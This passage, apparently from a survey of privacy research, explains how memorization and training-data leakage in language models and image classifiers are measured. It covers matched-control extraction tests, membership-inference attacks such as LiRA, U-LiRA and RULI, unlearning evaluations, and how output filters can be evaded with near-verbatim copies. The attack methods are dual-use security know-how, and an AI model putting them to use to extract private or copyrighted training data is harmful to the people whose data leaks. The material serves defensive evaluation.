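*p*(*s*) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as *s*) / (*N* + 1).

The tester claims memorization if this value is no greater than the chosen false positive rate (FPR). In an invented test with 19 controls, the highest control score is 3 × 10⁻⁵, the second-highest is 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the rest are below 10⁻⁸. The tester accepts an FPR of 10%.

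| Candidate | Score | Controls at least as high | *p*-value | Claim memorization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | Yes |
| B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 2/20 = 10% | Yes |
| C | 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3/20 = 15% | No |

If B were just another unseen passage, chosen like the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top two 10% of the time. This reasoning requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, whereas LiRA assumes they are normally distributed. It also means the tester can't achieve a false-positive rate below 5% with only 19 controls, however high a candidate scores. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

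This is nearly the same calculation as ranking a planted canary against unused ones. Planted and unused canaries come from the same random process, so they are exactly comparable, but with natural text the tester has to find comparable passages.

Comparing training passages with controls accounts for a chatbot that repeats its prompt, with no need for a special rule. The controls score as high as the training passages, so the threshold rises and no passage stands out. The comparison also accounts for repetitive text if the controls are equally repetitive. In an informal check, Llama 3.1 70B gave a high probability to further repetitions of "green pizza telescope", a phrase it is unlikely to have memorized.

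### Short and long matches on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, before its training as a chatbot. They tested 5,000 candidate passages from Wikipedia articles dated January 2021 to December 2023, all in the training data, and 5,000 control passages from articles dated 2024. In each test, they gave the model 50 tokens and scored either the next 10 or the next 50.

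With greedy decoding, the model either reproduces a passage or doesn't, so all reproduced passages get the same *p*-value. For 10 tokens, the extraction rate was 7.54% and the *p*-value was 1.84%, so unseen text would produce roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. The comparison can't show which matches belong to that quarter. For 50 tokens, the extraction rate was 0.74% and the *p*-value was 0.04%, but that *p*-value comes from a single matching control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

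Probabilities allow a stricter comparison. The last two columns of the table below show the threshold that gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, and the percentage of training passages above that threshold, minus 0.1 percentage points.

| Length of suffix | Reproduced by greedy decoding | *p*-value of a match | Probability threshold | Share above it, less the FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 0.95 | 1.06% |
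| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

The ten-token suffix gives an extraction rate ten times as high as the 50-token suffix, but the 50-token suffix reveals more than twice as much memorization. Models often predict ten tokens of unseen text with great confidence, so only near-certainty counts as evidence of memorization at that length. They almost never predict 50 tokens of unseen text exactly, so even a probability of one in 100,000 is evidence of memorization.

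The same adjustment helps compare models of different sizes. Larger models are better at predicting text in general, so a higher extraction rate doesn't necessarily mean they have memorized more. In a related test with 50-token suffixes, the adjusted share at a false-positive rate of about 1% was 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.08% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 11.38% for the 32-billion-parameter model. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the two larger models were almost equal, at 3.68% and 3.70%.

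These figures don't include everything the models memorized. The method limits false positives but doesn't measure how many memorized passages it misses. Most of the 5,000 training passages scored below the threshold, and the tester can't draw any conclusion about them. A different prompt might have extracted some of them. The method also compares each passage with other passages, so it can't show whether training changed the probability of an unusually difficult one. LiRA could detect such a change because it compares models trained with and without the passage.

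The false-positive guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of controls a tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the actual FPR exceeds the certified level for 44% of such sets, although it stays below 0.18% for 95% of them. The guarantee also applies to one candidate at a time, so a tester who checked 5,000 unseen passages would expect about five false claims.

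### Controls that are unseen and comparable

A control from after the training cutoff can still contain older text. Cooper and colleagues found such text in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls, ten of which were among the highest-scoring. These 12 raised the threshold, which hid memorization. At the strictest level, an FPR of about 0.02%, removing them increased the adjusted share from 0.44% to 3.06%. The error is conservative, because a control that the model has memorized can only reduce the memorization the test detects.

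A difference in date can bias the test in the opposite direction. The candidates are from 2021 to 2023 and the controls are from 2024, so the test has the same weakness as the membership tests that took their non-members from after the cutoff. If the controls are harder to predict only because they are newer, the threshold is too low and the real FPR is higher than the certified one. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such a mismatch and call their matching a best effort, but they don't report a blind baseline for the two sets.

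The effect is probably small for 50-token suffixes, because knowing about an event rarely lets a model write 50 tokens exactly. Articles that follow a template may be an exception. If volunteers created thousands of nearly identical village pages in 2022, the model could complete one of them from its knowledge of the others, and the 2024 articles might contain few such pages. The date could matter more for 10-token suffixes, where a correct name or year can decide the match, in which case the true false-positive share may be more than a quarter.

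Testers could check this by comparing articles from the weeks just before the cutoff with articles from the weeks just after it, as Meeus and colleagues did with arXiv papers. OLMo 2's training data is public, so testers could search it for near-copies of the controls instead of relying on dates.

Even well-matched controls only show how a typical candidate scores. A page in the training data that lists weekdays and dates would score far above the Wikipedia threshold, even though the model could have continued the list without having seen it. If such pages are equally common among the controls, the overall false positive rate is still correct, but the claim about that one page is wrong. Testing that page fairly requires other lists as controls. This matters most in lawsuits, which are often about one particular work.

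Some works have no close match. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so Cooper and colleagues suggest using a broader set of unseen texts, such as other mysteries, and stating clearly what the comparison was.

### Memorized novels and extractable passages

To test whole books, Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a book that the same author published after the model's training cutoff. They moved through each book in overlapping steps, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability it assigned to the next 50. They set a threshold at the highest probability in the later book, rounded up to a power of ten, and measured how much of the older book lay within passages whose probability exceeded it.

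Before setting the threshold, they removed quotations of earlier works from the later book. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has presumably seen many times. A person confirmed the source of each removed passage.

| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Share memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
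| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none |

These thresholds are very small because the probabilities of many tokens are multiplied together. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens is an average of about 38% per token. No 50-token passage of the author's own prose in *The Secret of Secrets* was more predictable than that.

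The book test has no certified false positive rate, because overlapping passages from one book aren't independent samples. The threshold depends on the single most predictable passage in the later book, and another book by the same author might have given a different threshold. Cooper and colleagues therefore also report the share of each book that exceeds the threshold by a factor of at least 100,000. For *The Da Vinci Code*, that share is 55.6%, so most of the result doesn't depend on borderline passages.

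*Killer Instinct*, a 2006 novel in the training data, had only one passage above the threshold. If older prose cleared the threshold just by being older, the book should have had many more, so this result suggests that age alone does not explain the high scores. Fame could still account for part of the difference between the books, since the web has many summaries and discussions of *The Da Vinci Code*. Exposure to the plot and characters makes some sentences easier to predict, but it seems unlikely to explain passages 100,000 times as probable as anything in a later novel from the same series.

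A user could not realistically extract most of this memorized text. Within 100,000 attempts, a user could expect to obtain 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, all from passages with a probability of at least about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or an average of 81% per token. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it scores above the threshold from the matched comparison and someone would be almost certain to generate it within a realistic number of attempts.

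Allowing up to five changed tokens raises the extractable share to 18.7% but, strangely, lowers the memorized share from 68.5% to 51.5%. The search that adds up the probabilities of near-verbatim versions gives only a lower bound, and it misses much of the text with very low probabilities.

The extractable share also depends on how someone uses the model. With a beam search that takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts, Cooper and colleagues recovered 10.4% of the book word for word. This included 1.8% of the book that a user couldn't count on obtaining in 100,000 random attempts. A limit on the number of queries would protect those passages from a chatbot's users, but not from someone who has downloaded the weights and can run the search.

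A court may have to decide which percentage matters. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* predicts that courts applying current copyright law will find a copy inside a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. On that reading, the 12.3% is more relevant than the 68.5%, although a court may not consider extraction straightforward if it takes 100,000 attempts per passage, with the exact preceding 50 tokens as the prompt. If a court did find a copy in the weights, creating the model or downloading it to a company's server would be copying, even if nobody ever prompted it for text from the novel. The developer could still argue fair use.

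## Privacy defences that pass membership tests and still leak

A matched comparison helps a tester avoid finding memorization where there is none. In tests of privacy defences, the more common error is for a developer to conclude that a leak has stopped when it hasn't.

Differential privacy provably limits leakage, but it usually makes a model less accurate. Researchers have therefore proposed many empirical or heuristic defences, which have no such proof, and mostly test them with membership attacks. Aerni and colleagues argue that these tests can make a defence look better than it is, because the test may average over many records, the attack may not suit the defence, or the differentially private model used for comparison may be badly tuned. They re-tested five defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and found serious leakage in all five.

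### One exposed person among 50,000

Aerni and colleagues invented a deliberately useless defence called "name and shame" to show how averaging over people can hide a leak. The defence outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. That person has no privacy, while everyone else has perfect privacy.

Suppose a tester runs a membership test on 50,000 records, a random half of which are members. The best an attacker can do is to use the output for the named person and guess at random about everyone else, flagging some share *f* of them. If the named person is a member, the attacker flags that record correctly, and the TPR exceeds the FPR by (1 − *f*)/25,000. If not, the attacker leaves the record unflagged, and the difference is *f*/25,000. Each case occurs half of the time, so the average difference is 1/50,000. In general,

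TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|*D*|,

where |*D*| is the number of records in the test. With 50,000 records, the leak adds at most 0.002 percentage points. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR would be 0.102%, which any reader would take for a failed attack. But an attacker who cares only about the named person is right every time.

Real models have a milder version of this problem. Aerni and colleagues used LiRA to attack 20,000 undefended classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Across all pictures, the attack identified about 4% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%. They then measured the attack's success on each picture separately across the training runs, using a threshold set for that picture. For the most exposed picture, the TPR was 99.9% at the same FPR. The most exposed pictures tend to be mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car,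 or a boat on land.

Few testers can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues therefore propose planting 500 canaries, each in a random half of 64 models, and reporting the attack's success on the canaries alone. This gives 32,000 guesses, about 16,000 of them on non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means wrongly labelling about 16 non-members as members.

The canaries have to be about as exposed as the worst real record. The 500 most exposed real pictures don't meet this standard, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. The attack found only 63% of the 500. Its success rate on pictures with random wrong labels came close to the 99.9%, since a model can learn a random label only by memorizing it. The canaries also shouldn't resemble each other. A model trained on hundreds of pictures of boats on land learns that boats can be on land, so it doesn't have to memorize any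 one picture.

### Attacks that suit the defence

HAMP, one of the five defences, trains the model to be less confident. When someone queries the finished model, HAMP also replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. LiRA, which relies on confidence scores, found only 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

But HAMP doesn't change which class the model ranks first. Aerni and colleagues ran the model on 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each picture and recorded which ones it classified correctly. A simple classifier, trained on reference models, turned the 18 results into a membership score. This attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA, although it used less information from the model. HAMP had hidden the evidence of membership from one kind of attack without removing it. A better attack might find still more members,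 because LiRA found over twice as many mislabelled canaries when it had access to the confidence scores before HAMP replaced them.

In self-supervised learning (SSL), a developer first trains a network, the encoder, to give altered copies of the same unlabelled picture similar internal representations. The developer then uses labels to train a simple classifier on top of the encoder. SSL was not designed to resist membership inference, but it can look private under a standard attack because the classifier's confidence reveals little about what the encoder memorized. Aerni and colleagues instead measured how similar the representations of two altered copies were. On MoCo, a version of SSL, this raised the true-positive rate (TPR) from 2.0% to 3.6% for an attacker who saw only the classifier's outputs, and to 23.6% for one with access to the encoder.

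A defence can also protect ordinary records while failing on a type of record that its designers didn't consider. SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns from their predictions, using for each picture only the models that didn't train on it. SELENA's designers proved that the predictions for a picture reveal nothing about its own membership. The proof doesn't cover what they reveal about *other* pictures. Suppose the training data contains a picture of a cat mislabelled "truck" and a near-copy of that picture. When the final model learns about the near-copy, it may consult models that trained on the mislabelled picture, and they will probably answer "truck".

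The attack found 13.8% of ordinary mislabelled canaries in SELENA but 52.7% of those with a planted duplicate. The second rate was close to 50% because each duplicate was in the training data only half of the time. When Aerni and colleagues always included a copy with the same wrong label, the attack found 99.7%. SELENA's designers had conjectured that such pairs were unlikely in practice. CIFAR-10 does contain near-duplicates with different labels, including two similar birds, one of them labelled "airplane", but a search found no pair in which both labels were wrong.

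For the two remaining defences, changing the canaries was enough to expose the leakage without a new attack. RelaxLoss reverses the direction of training whenever the average loss of a batch of pictures falls below a target. The average can stay at the target even if the model has memorized one unusual picture in the batch, which may be why this defence did so badly on mislabelled canaries.

Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains one model on private pictures, generates synthetic pictures from it, and trains a second model on those alone. LiRA found 72.2% of the mislabelled canaries by querying the second model, although some earlier researchers had argued that such methods were private because the synthetic pictures didn't look like the training pictures. Synthetic text can leak private data in a similar way, as the attacks on canaries in generated emails and reviews showed.

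### Original and revised figures

The results below come from Aerni and colleagues' own versions of the defences, not from the papers that introduced them. The first column of results shows LiRA's TPR on random CIFAR-10 pictures, the test many researchers would have used for these defences. The second shows the TPR on canaries, with an adapted attack where Aerni and colleagues had one. Both are at an FPR of 0.1%.

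| Training method | Random pictures | Canaries | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| SSL (SimCLR version) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| SSL (MoCo version) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DFKD | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
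| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| No defence | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

The revised figures for the five defences are 7 to 56 times the standard ones, a difference Aerni and colleagues summarize as an order of magnitude. DFKD appeared to be the most private of the five in the standard test but was second-worst by the revised figures.

Part of the increase comes from the choice of records, because canaries are easier to detect in any model. Even without a defence, the TPR rose more than sevenfold, from 13.4% to 100%. A fairer test compares each defence with the undefended model on the same canaries. By that comparison, HAMP provides some protection, since the attack missed more than 70% of the canaries. The SSL figures assume that the attacker has the encoder, and the SSL canaries came from a different image collection. These figures show what the method can leak, but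 not that any image in CIFAR-10 leaks that much.

### Differentially private training as a baseline

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence and adds noise at every step of training. More noise strengthens the privacy guarantee but reduces accuracy.

Researchers who propose a heuristic defence usually compare it with a DP-SGD model with a moderate guarantee, such as an ε of 8 or less. On CIFAR-10, such a model is much less accurate than the heuristic defences. The original evaluations of the five defences included no DP-SGD model with an accuracy above 80%, so a reader could easily conclude that only the heuristic defences were usable.

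Aerni and colleagues point out that this holds DP-SGD to a stricter standard, because the heuristic defences guarantee nothing. To make DP-SGD about as accurate as its rivals, they reduced the noise and used newer training techniques. The resulting ε was above 3,000 for the medium version and above 100 million for the high version, so the guarantees are meaningless. Yet at about 88% model accuracy, the attack found only 2.7% of the canaries, compared with 28.5% for HAMP, the best of the heuristic defences. Limiting the influence of every record probably helps most with the unusual ones, which would otherwise change the weights the most.

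DP-SGD lost its advantage at its highest accuracy, 91.8%, where it leaked more than SELENA and was less accurate. With such a large ε, DP-SGD is itself a heuristic defence. Its low measured leakage depends on the attacks tried so far, and someone may still find a stronger one. Aerni and colleagues used ordinary LiRA against it because they knew of no better attack on the finished model, and they reported the highest TPR over three kinds of canary.

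### What applies to language models

All of these models were image classifiers, but the argument about averaging is only arithmetic, so it applies equally to language models. The need to adapt the attack also applies to them. A company that hides token probabilities from its users defeats attacks that compute the loss, but the text the model writes may still contain information about its training data.

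The percentages from the CIFAR-10 experiments don't carry over to language models. An image classifier typically trains on each picture dozens of times, while a language model may see most of its training texts only once, which makes those texts harder to detect. A language model that a company fine-tunes for several passes on its own emails is closer to the CIFAR-10 experiments, and the company may also be able to train the dozens of extra models that the test requires.

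The success of DP-SGD with very little noise is also specific to this task. It would take a similar experiment to learn whether it beats other defences for language models of the same quality. Text is also harder to protect because DP-SGD usually limits the influence of a single training example, and a person's address may appear in many.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their data. If a model has trained on that data, the only certain way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods try to approximate that result by changing the existing model. They may raise the loss on the data to be deleted, train further on the data that stays, or both.

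Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted LiRA to test such methods. Their attack, U-LiRA, changes one of LiRA's two groups of reference models. The models in that group are trained on the text and then put through the unlearning method, while those in the other group are trained without the text. If the unlearning worked perfectly, both groups would have the same distribution of scores and the attacker could only guess.

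Researchers had mostly used a weaker test that applies one rule to all texts. Hayes and colleagues used a version for comparison that trains a simple classifier to separate deleted examples from unseen ones by the model's outputs. A single rule works poorly when some examples are naturally easier than others, the problem LiRA was designed to solve.

Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA with the weaker test on CIFAR-10 by deleting 200 pictures of one class at a time. Before any unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. They then tried seven unlearning methods. The two most successful were SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on deleted pictures away from the original ones, and a method that trains further on the remaining pictures while pushing many weights towards zero. After these two methods, the weaker test was right less than 55% of the time, which looks close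 to guessing, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the weaker test was right 54% of the time, U-LiRA was right 58% to 62% of the time.

That success rate is still modest, but it is an average over pictures. For every method, some deleted pictures were easier to identify after unlearning than before.

Both tests ranked the methods in a similar order. But the standard test, which is easier to run, would have misled a developer choosing between the five defences on CIFAR-10, because it ranked DFKD as the most private.

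### When a model forgets too much

Hayes and colleagues also tested unlearning in a language model. They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 public question-and-answer examples and 300 invented ones: 100 random strings, 100 questions about private details such as a person's salary, and 100 questions with false answers. After 15 passes, the model could complete all 300 invented examples. They then tried to remove one group at a time, either by raising the model's loss on that group or by training it further on the remaining examples.

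U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% except on the random strings. These became hard to identify after two passes of further training on the remaining examples, but by the tenth pass the attack was again as successful as before the unlearning.

The attack worked again because unlearning had raised the loss on the strings too far. Suppose a model that never saw a string has a loss of about 6 on it, and a model that memorized it has a loss of 0.5. Unlearning should bring the loss back to about 6. If the loss reaches 9, the string stands out again, because a model that had never seen it would not assign it such a low probability. A plain loss attack, which flags only low losses, would confidently classify the string as a non-member, and the tester would report excellent privacy. But anyone who knew the normal loss could tell that the developer had deleted the string.

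Different examples also reach the right loss at different times, so no single stopping point suits all of them. Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this by no longer unlearning a string once its probability had fallen to the level assigned by a model not trained on it. The probability of many strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

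These results are less certain than the ones on pictures. The comparison models had trained on none of the 300 invented examples, while the models under test still had the 200 that the researchers hadn't tried to remove. A properly retrained model would also have kept those 200, so some of U-LiRA's success may come from their effect. The researchers also used only ten reference models for each curve, and the 15 passes had made the model memorize the examples unusually well.

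U-LiRA can also miss leakage because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and an unlearning method could produce scores that don't. In one constructed example, deleted texts scored either high or low, with the same average and spread as unseen texts. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while an attack that fitted a more flexible curve was right nearly 80%.

### Deleted, or never there

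Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) use flexible curves of this kind in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. They also object to U-LiRA's choice of comparison. Unlearning changes a model's scores on many texts, including texts it never saw, so a difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one may have nothing to do with whether the tested text was in the training data. The objection applies to the PaLM 2 experiment, but apparently not to the CIFAR-10 experiment, where Hayes and colleagues took both groups from models that had gone through unlearning.

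The attack by Naderloui and colleagues, called RULI, separates two questions:

| Question | Models to compare with the unlearned ones |
|---|---|
| Can an outsider tell whether the developer deleted this text or never had it? | Models that never saw the text but have unlearned other texts |
| Does the model treat the text as a retrained model would? | Models that trained without the text and went through no unlearning |

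RULI also targets records that a model memorizes easily. On CIFAR-10, the researchers mixed such pictures with others that are hard to detect and deleted them together. These are the TPRs at an FPR of 1% for the easily memorized pictures after SCRUB, next to those for random pictures of a single class:

| Attack | Random pictures of one class | Easily memorized pictures |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA, as re-implemented by the researchers | 1.1% | 8.6% |
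| RULI | 1.7% | 11.8% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing better records, and the new attack added relatively little.

With the method that pushes weights towards zero, RULI found only 1.4% of the easily memorized pictures, so an outsider could rarely tell which ones the developer had deleted. But it could distinguish the unlearned models from retrained ones 81% of the time. A method can therefore keep the deletion private without producing the model that retraining would have. The 1.4% matters to a person who wants to hide that their record was ever there, but a regulator who wants proof of removal would look at the 81%.

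Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2 small, on text from Wikipedia and tried to remove short sequences that the models had memorized. At a false-positive rate of 1%, RULI identified up to 54% of the deleted sequences after unlearning with a method that raises the model's loss on them. This maximum comes from very small models and sequences chosen because they were memorized, so it doesn't predict how much of an ordinary document would remain in a large model. It does show that a common type of unlearning can fail on the text that most needs removing.

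### What deletion does to the data that stays

Deleting some people's data from a model can also make other people's data less private. Hayes and colleagues tested a method that raises the model's loss on the deleted pictures while training it further on the rest. It made nearly 70% of the kept pictures easier to identify as training data. Repeated training on the kept pictures is a likely cause, since it may make the model memorize them better.

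Retraining may have a similar effect. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) ran a standard membership attack on image classifiers before and after retraining them without some of the data. The share of kept pictures that the attack flagged as members rose from 80.3% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.3% to 83.4% on the larger TinyImageNet. But these are true positive rates without the matching false positive rates. If the attack also flagged more unseen pictures after retraining, the kept ones may be no easier to pick out than before.

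Fu and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the versions of the model from before and after the deletion. Their attack uses the change in the model's predictions to sort records into deleted, kept and unseen. On TinyImageNet, it was right 95.6% of the time, even though the unlearning method had retrained every part of the model that had used the deleted data. They report that the attack worked in all their settings, including one with a language model. A test of the final model alone can't detect this leak, because it comes from the difference between the two versions. The risk is obvious for models with public weights, since anyone who downloaded the old version can keep it.

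Unlearning methods differ in how they affect the privacy of kept data. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers for images and tabular data. One method made deleted records harder to identify but kept records easier to identify. Raising the loss on deleted records often weakened the evidence of membership for both groups. Another method, SCRUB, had little effect on the kept records.

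Unlearning can also make a model worse for people with unusual records. Naderloui and colleagues' classifiers still labelled 94.8% of all kept CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after unlearning with the method that pushes weights towards zero, but only 45.1% of the kept pictures that are easily memorized. Retrained classifiers labelled 96.2% of those easily memorized pictures correctly. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed almost all of this drop.

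All the percentages for kept data come from image classifiers. The same mechanism could operate in a language model further trained on the remaining text, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

### The case for heuristic defences and averages

Developers have good reasons to want a defence without a proof. Retraining a large language model after every deletion request is infeasible, and strong differential privacy can make a model too inaccurate to use. Its proof also covers situations that rarely occur, such as an attacker choosing the whole training set. Aerni and colleagues accept that practical security often works without proofs. AES encryption, for example, has no proof of security, while schemes that have one require far more computation.

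AES is trusted because experts who knew exactly how it worked spent decades trying to break it. A new privacy defence that has faced only one standard attack hasn't earned the same trust. The comparison with AES therefore supports heuristic defences, but not how researchers have usually tested them.

The argument about realistic attackers is stronger, because LiRA requires dozens of reference models and a good sample of similar data, and many real attackers have neither. A developer can reasonably decide to defend only against, say, people who query a chatbot, but the test should then use the best attack available to those people. Against HAMP, the better attack needed less from the model than LiRA did. A developer who has released a model's weights also can't withdraw them when someone publishes a stronger attack.

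The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The high-accuracy version of DP-SGD raised the classifier's error rate from 5.9% with no defence to 8.9%, an increase of about half, which might be unacceptable for a medical model. SELENA was more accurate than DP-SGD but leaked more, so a developer might still prefer it if the records weren't very sensitive. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2020 that when data contains many rare cases, a classifier has to memorize some of their labels to be as accurate as possible. If that applies to CIFAR-10, no defence could protect the most unusual pictures without some loss of accuracy. The computation DP-SGD requires is a weaker objection, because its models took about as much computation to train as the least demanding of the five defences.

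Developers also need average measures to judge total harm. If an attack confidently identifies 4% of 25,000 members, about 1,000 people are exposed. A test that reported only the most exposed record would give the same result for a model that leaks one person's membership and a model that leaks everyone's. The average is misleading only when someone uses it to reassure a particular person or to meet a standard such as the EDPB's, which applies to "any data subject".

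### What a credible evaluation reports

Suppose that a company fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 customer emails with a new defence, and announces that a membership attack found only 0.2% of the emails at an FPR of 0.1%. To believe that the defence works, a customer would need to know the following:

- What the attacker could see and do. The company should say whether the attacker had the weights, the token probabilities or only the generated text, and whether they could compare two versions of the model.
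- How the attack did on the most vulnerable emails as well as on all of them. The company can plant canaries that imitate unusual emails, and should explain why it expects the model to memorize them. It also needs enough canaries and models to measure an FPR of 0.1%.
- How the same attack did on the same canaries without the defence. If it found few of them there too, the low figure says more about the attack than about the defence.
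- How the company tried to break the defence. Someone who knows how it works should have designed an attack against it, and the company should report the attempts that failed as well as the best result.
- How a well-tuned DP-SGD model compares at the same quality of output. The company should state its ε even if the guarantee is meaningless, so that nobody mistakes a good test result for a proof.

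If the company later deletes some customers' emails, it should compare the new model with models that never had those emails, including some that have unlearned other emails. It should check for suspiciously high losses as well as suspiciously low ones, and repeat the test on the emails that stay. Otherwise, customers who never requested a deletion could not tell whether someone else's request had made their own emails easier to identify.

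## Defences that stop exact copies and leave other leakage

Extraction rates, like weak membership attacks, can make a defence look better than it is. If a defence removes exact copies and the tester counts only exact copies, the count will fall even if the model still outputs the same information in another form.

### How an output filter works

An output filter compares what a model is about to write with a store of training text. The simplest kind checks the finished output and has the model try again if there is a match. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense*, built one that works token by token:

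1. The model proposes its most probable next token.
2. The filter joins that token to the nine before it, including any from the prompt, and looks up the run of ten in the store.
3. If the run is there, the filter sets the token's probability to zero, and the model proposes its next choice.
4. If not, the model writes the token and moves on.

Searching the whole training set at every step would take too long, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether a set contains an item. It never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes reports one that isn't there. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it needs about 9.6 bits per item, however long the item is. The researchers stored only the runs that occur at least ten times in the Pile, which took 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for every run.

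Suppose the store does contain every run of ten tokens in the training data. The model then can't output ten consecutive tokens of any training text, so it can't reproduce a 50-token suffix. The exact-match extraction rate is therefore zero, even if the model has memorized its entire training set.

The test used a sample of 30,000 sequences that gives extra weight to repeated text. Without the filter, a GPT-Neo model with six billion parameters completed more than 12,000 of them word for word. With the filter, it completed four, which were missing from the store because they occur fewer than ten times in the Pile.

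### Near-copies that pass the filter

If a 50-token output differs from the training text only at tokens 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41, no ten consecutive tokens match, and the filter lets it through. With only five changes, the output would still count as near-verbatim by the tolerance described in the section on extraction rates.

Models produce such near-copies without special prompting. When the filter blocks the most probable token, the model may produce a synonym, a misspelling or an extra space instead, and can then return to the memorized text. In most of the outputs that Ippolito and colleagues examined, the filter changed fewer than five of the 50 tokens.

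They measured the remaining similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the short runs of words that two texts share. Without the filter, larger models wrote continuations much closer to the training text than smaller models did. With it, the score stayed around 0.6 for models of every size. The filter therefore reduced copying, but some outputs remained very close to the original. Many of these were lists of numbers, so telling how many were leaks would require a matched comparison.

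The researchers also checked the outputs of unfiltered models for approximate copies, counting any continuation with a BLEU score above 0.75 as memorized. This found up to twice as many memorized sequences as exact matching. They warn that the threshold may include some outputs a person wouldn't call copies and miss others a person would.

GitHub's Copilot, a commercial code assistant, had the same weakness. Its optional filter blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With the filter on, Copilot still produced near-copies of texts that occur many times in the Pile, with changes in capitalization or spacing, or small mistakes. These are individual examples from 2022, so they don't show how often this happened or how the current product behaves.

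Cooper and colleagues, in their later work on near-verbatim extraction, found some passages that a model could never produce exactly but had a more than 85% chance of producing nearly verbatim. Their models had no output filter, but a filter that rejected only exact copies of the whole passage would not change that chance.

Filters can also miss short secrets. "The spare key is in the teapot" has 30 characters, so a filter with a threshold of 150 would let a model write it exactly. A lower threshold can block phrases that people need. Even the ten-token filter blocks the full names of some American laws.

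A filter can also leak information itself, because users who can tell when it blocks a continuation have evidence that the text was in the training data. This hardly matters for public code, but it could matter a great deal for a hospital's records.

### Removing repeated text before training

Deduplication removes repeated text from the training data, which changes what the model learns. Developers often remove duplicate web pages, but the same quotation, advertisement or legal notice can still appear on thousands of different pages.

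Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in a model's output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If the same relationship held at lower counts, doubling the number of copies would make a passage eight times as likely to appear.

They then compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4, the collection of web text, and the other on a version of C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. They generated a million texts from each model and searched them for 400-character passages that also occurred in the training data. They also tested how well three membership scores separated the copied passages from new text by the same model.

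| | Model trained on C4 | Model trained on deduplicated C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Different training passages in the output | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
| AUC, comparison with a reference model | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| AUC, comparison with the compressed size (zlib) | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| AUC, comparison with the same text in lower case | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Deduplication cut copying by about 95%, and earlier work had found that it doesn't make the model worse at predicting text. The model trained on deduplicated data seems to have memorized less, whereas an output filter only hides what a model has memorized. But when this model did copy something, comparison with a reference model could identify the copied text almost as well as before. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few passages it still copied may have been unusual, which would make them easier to recognize.

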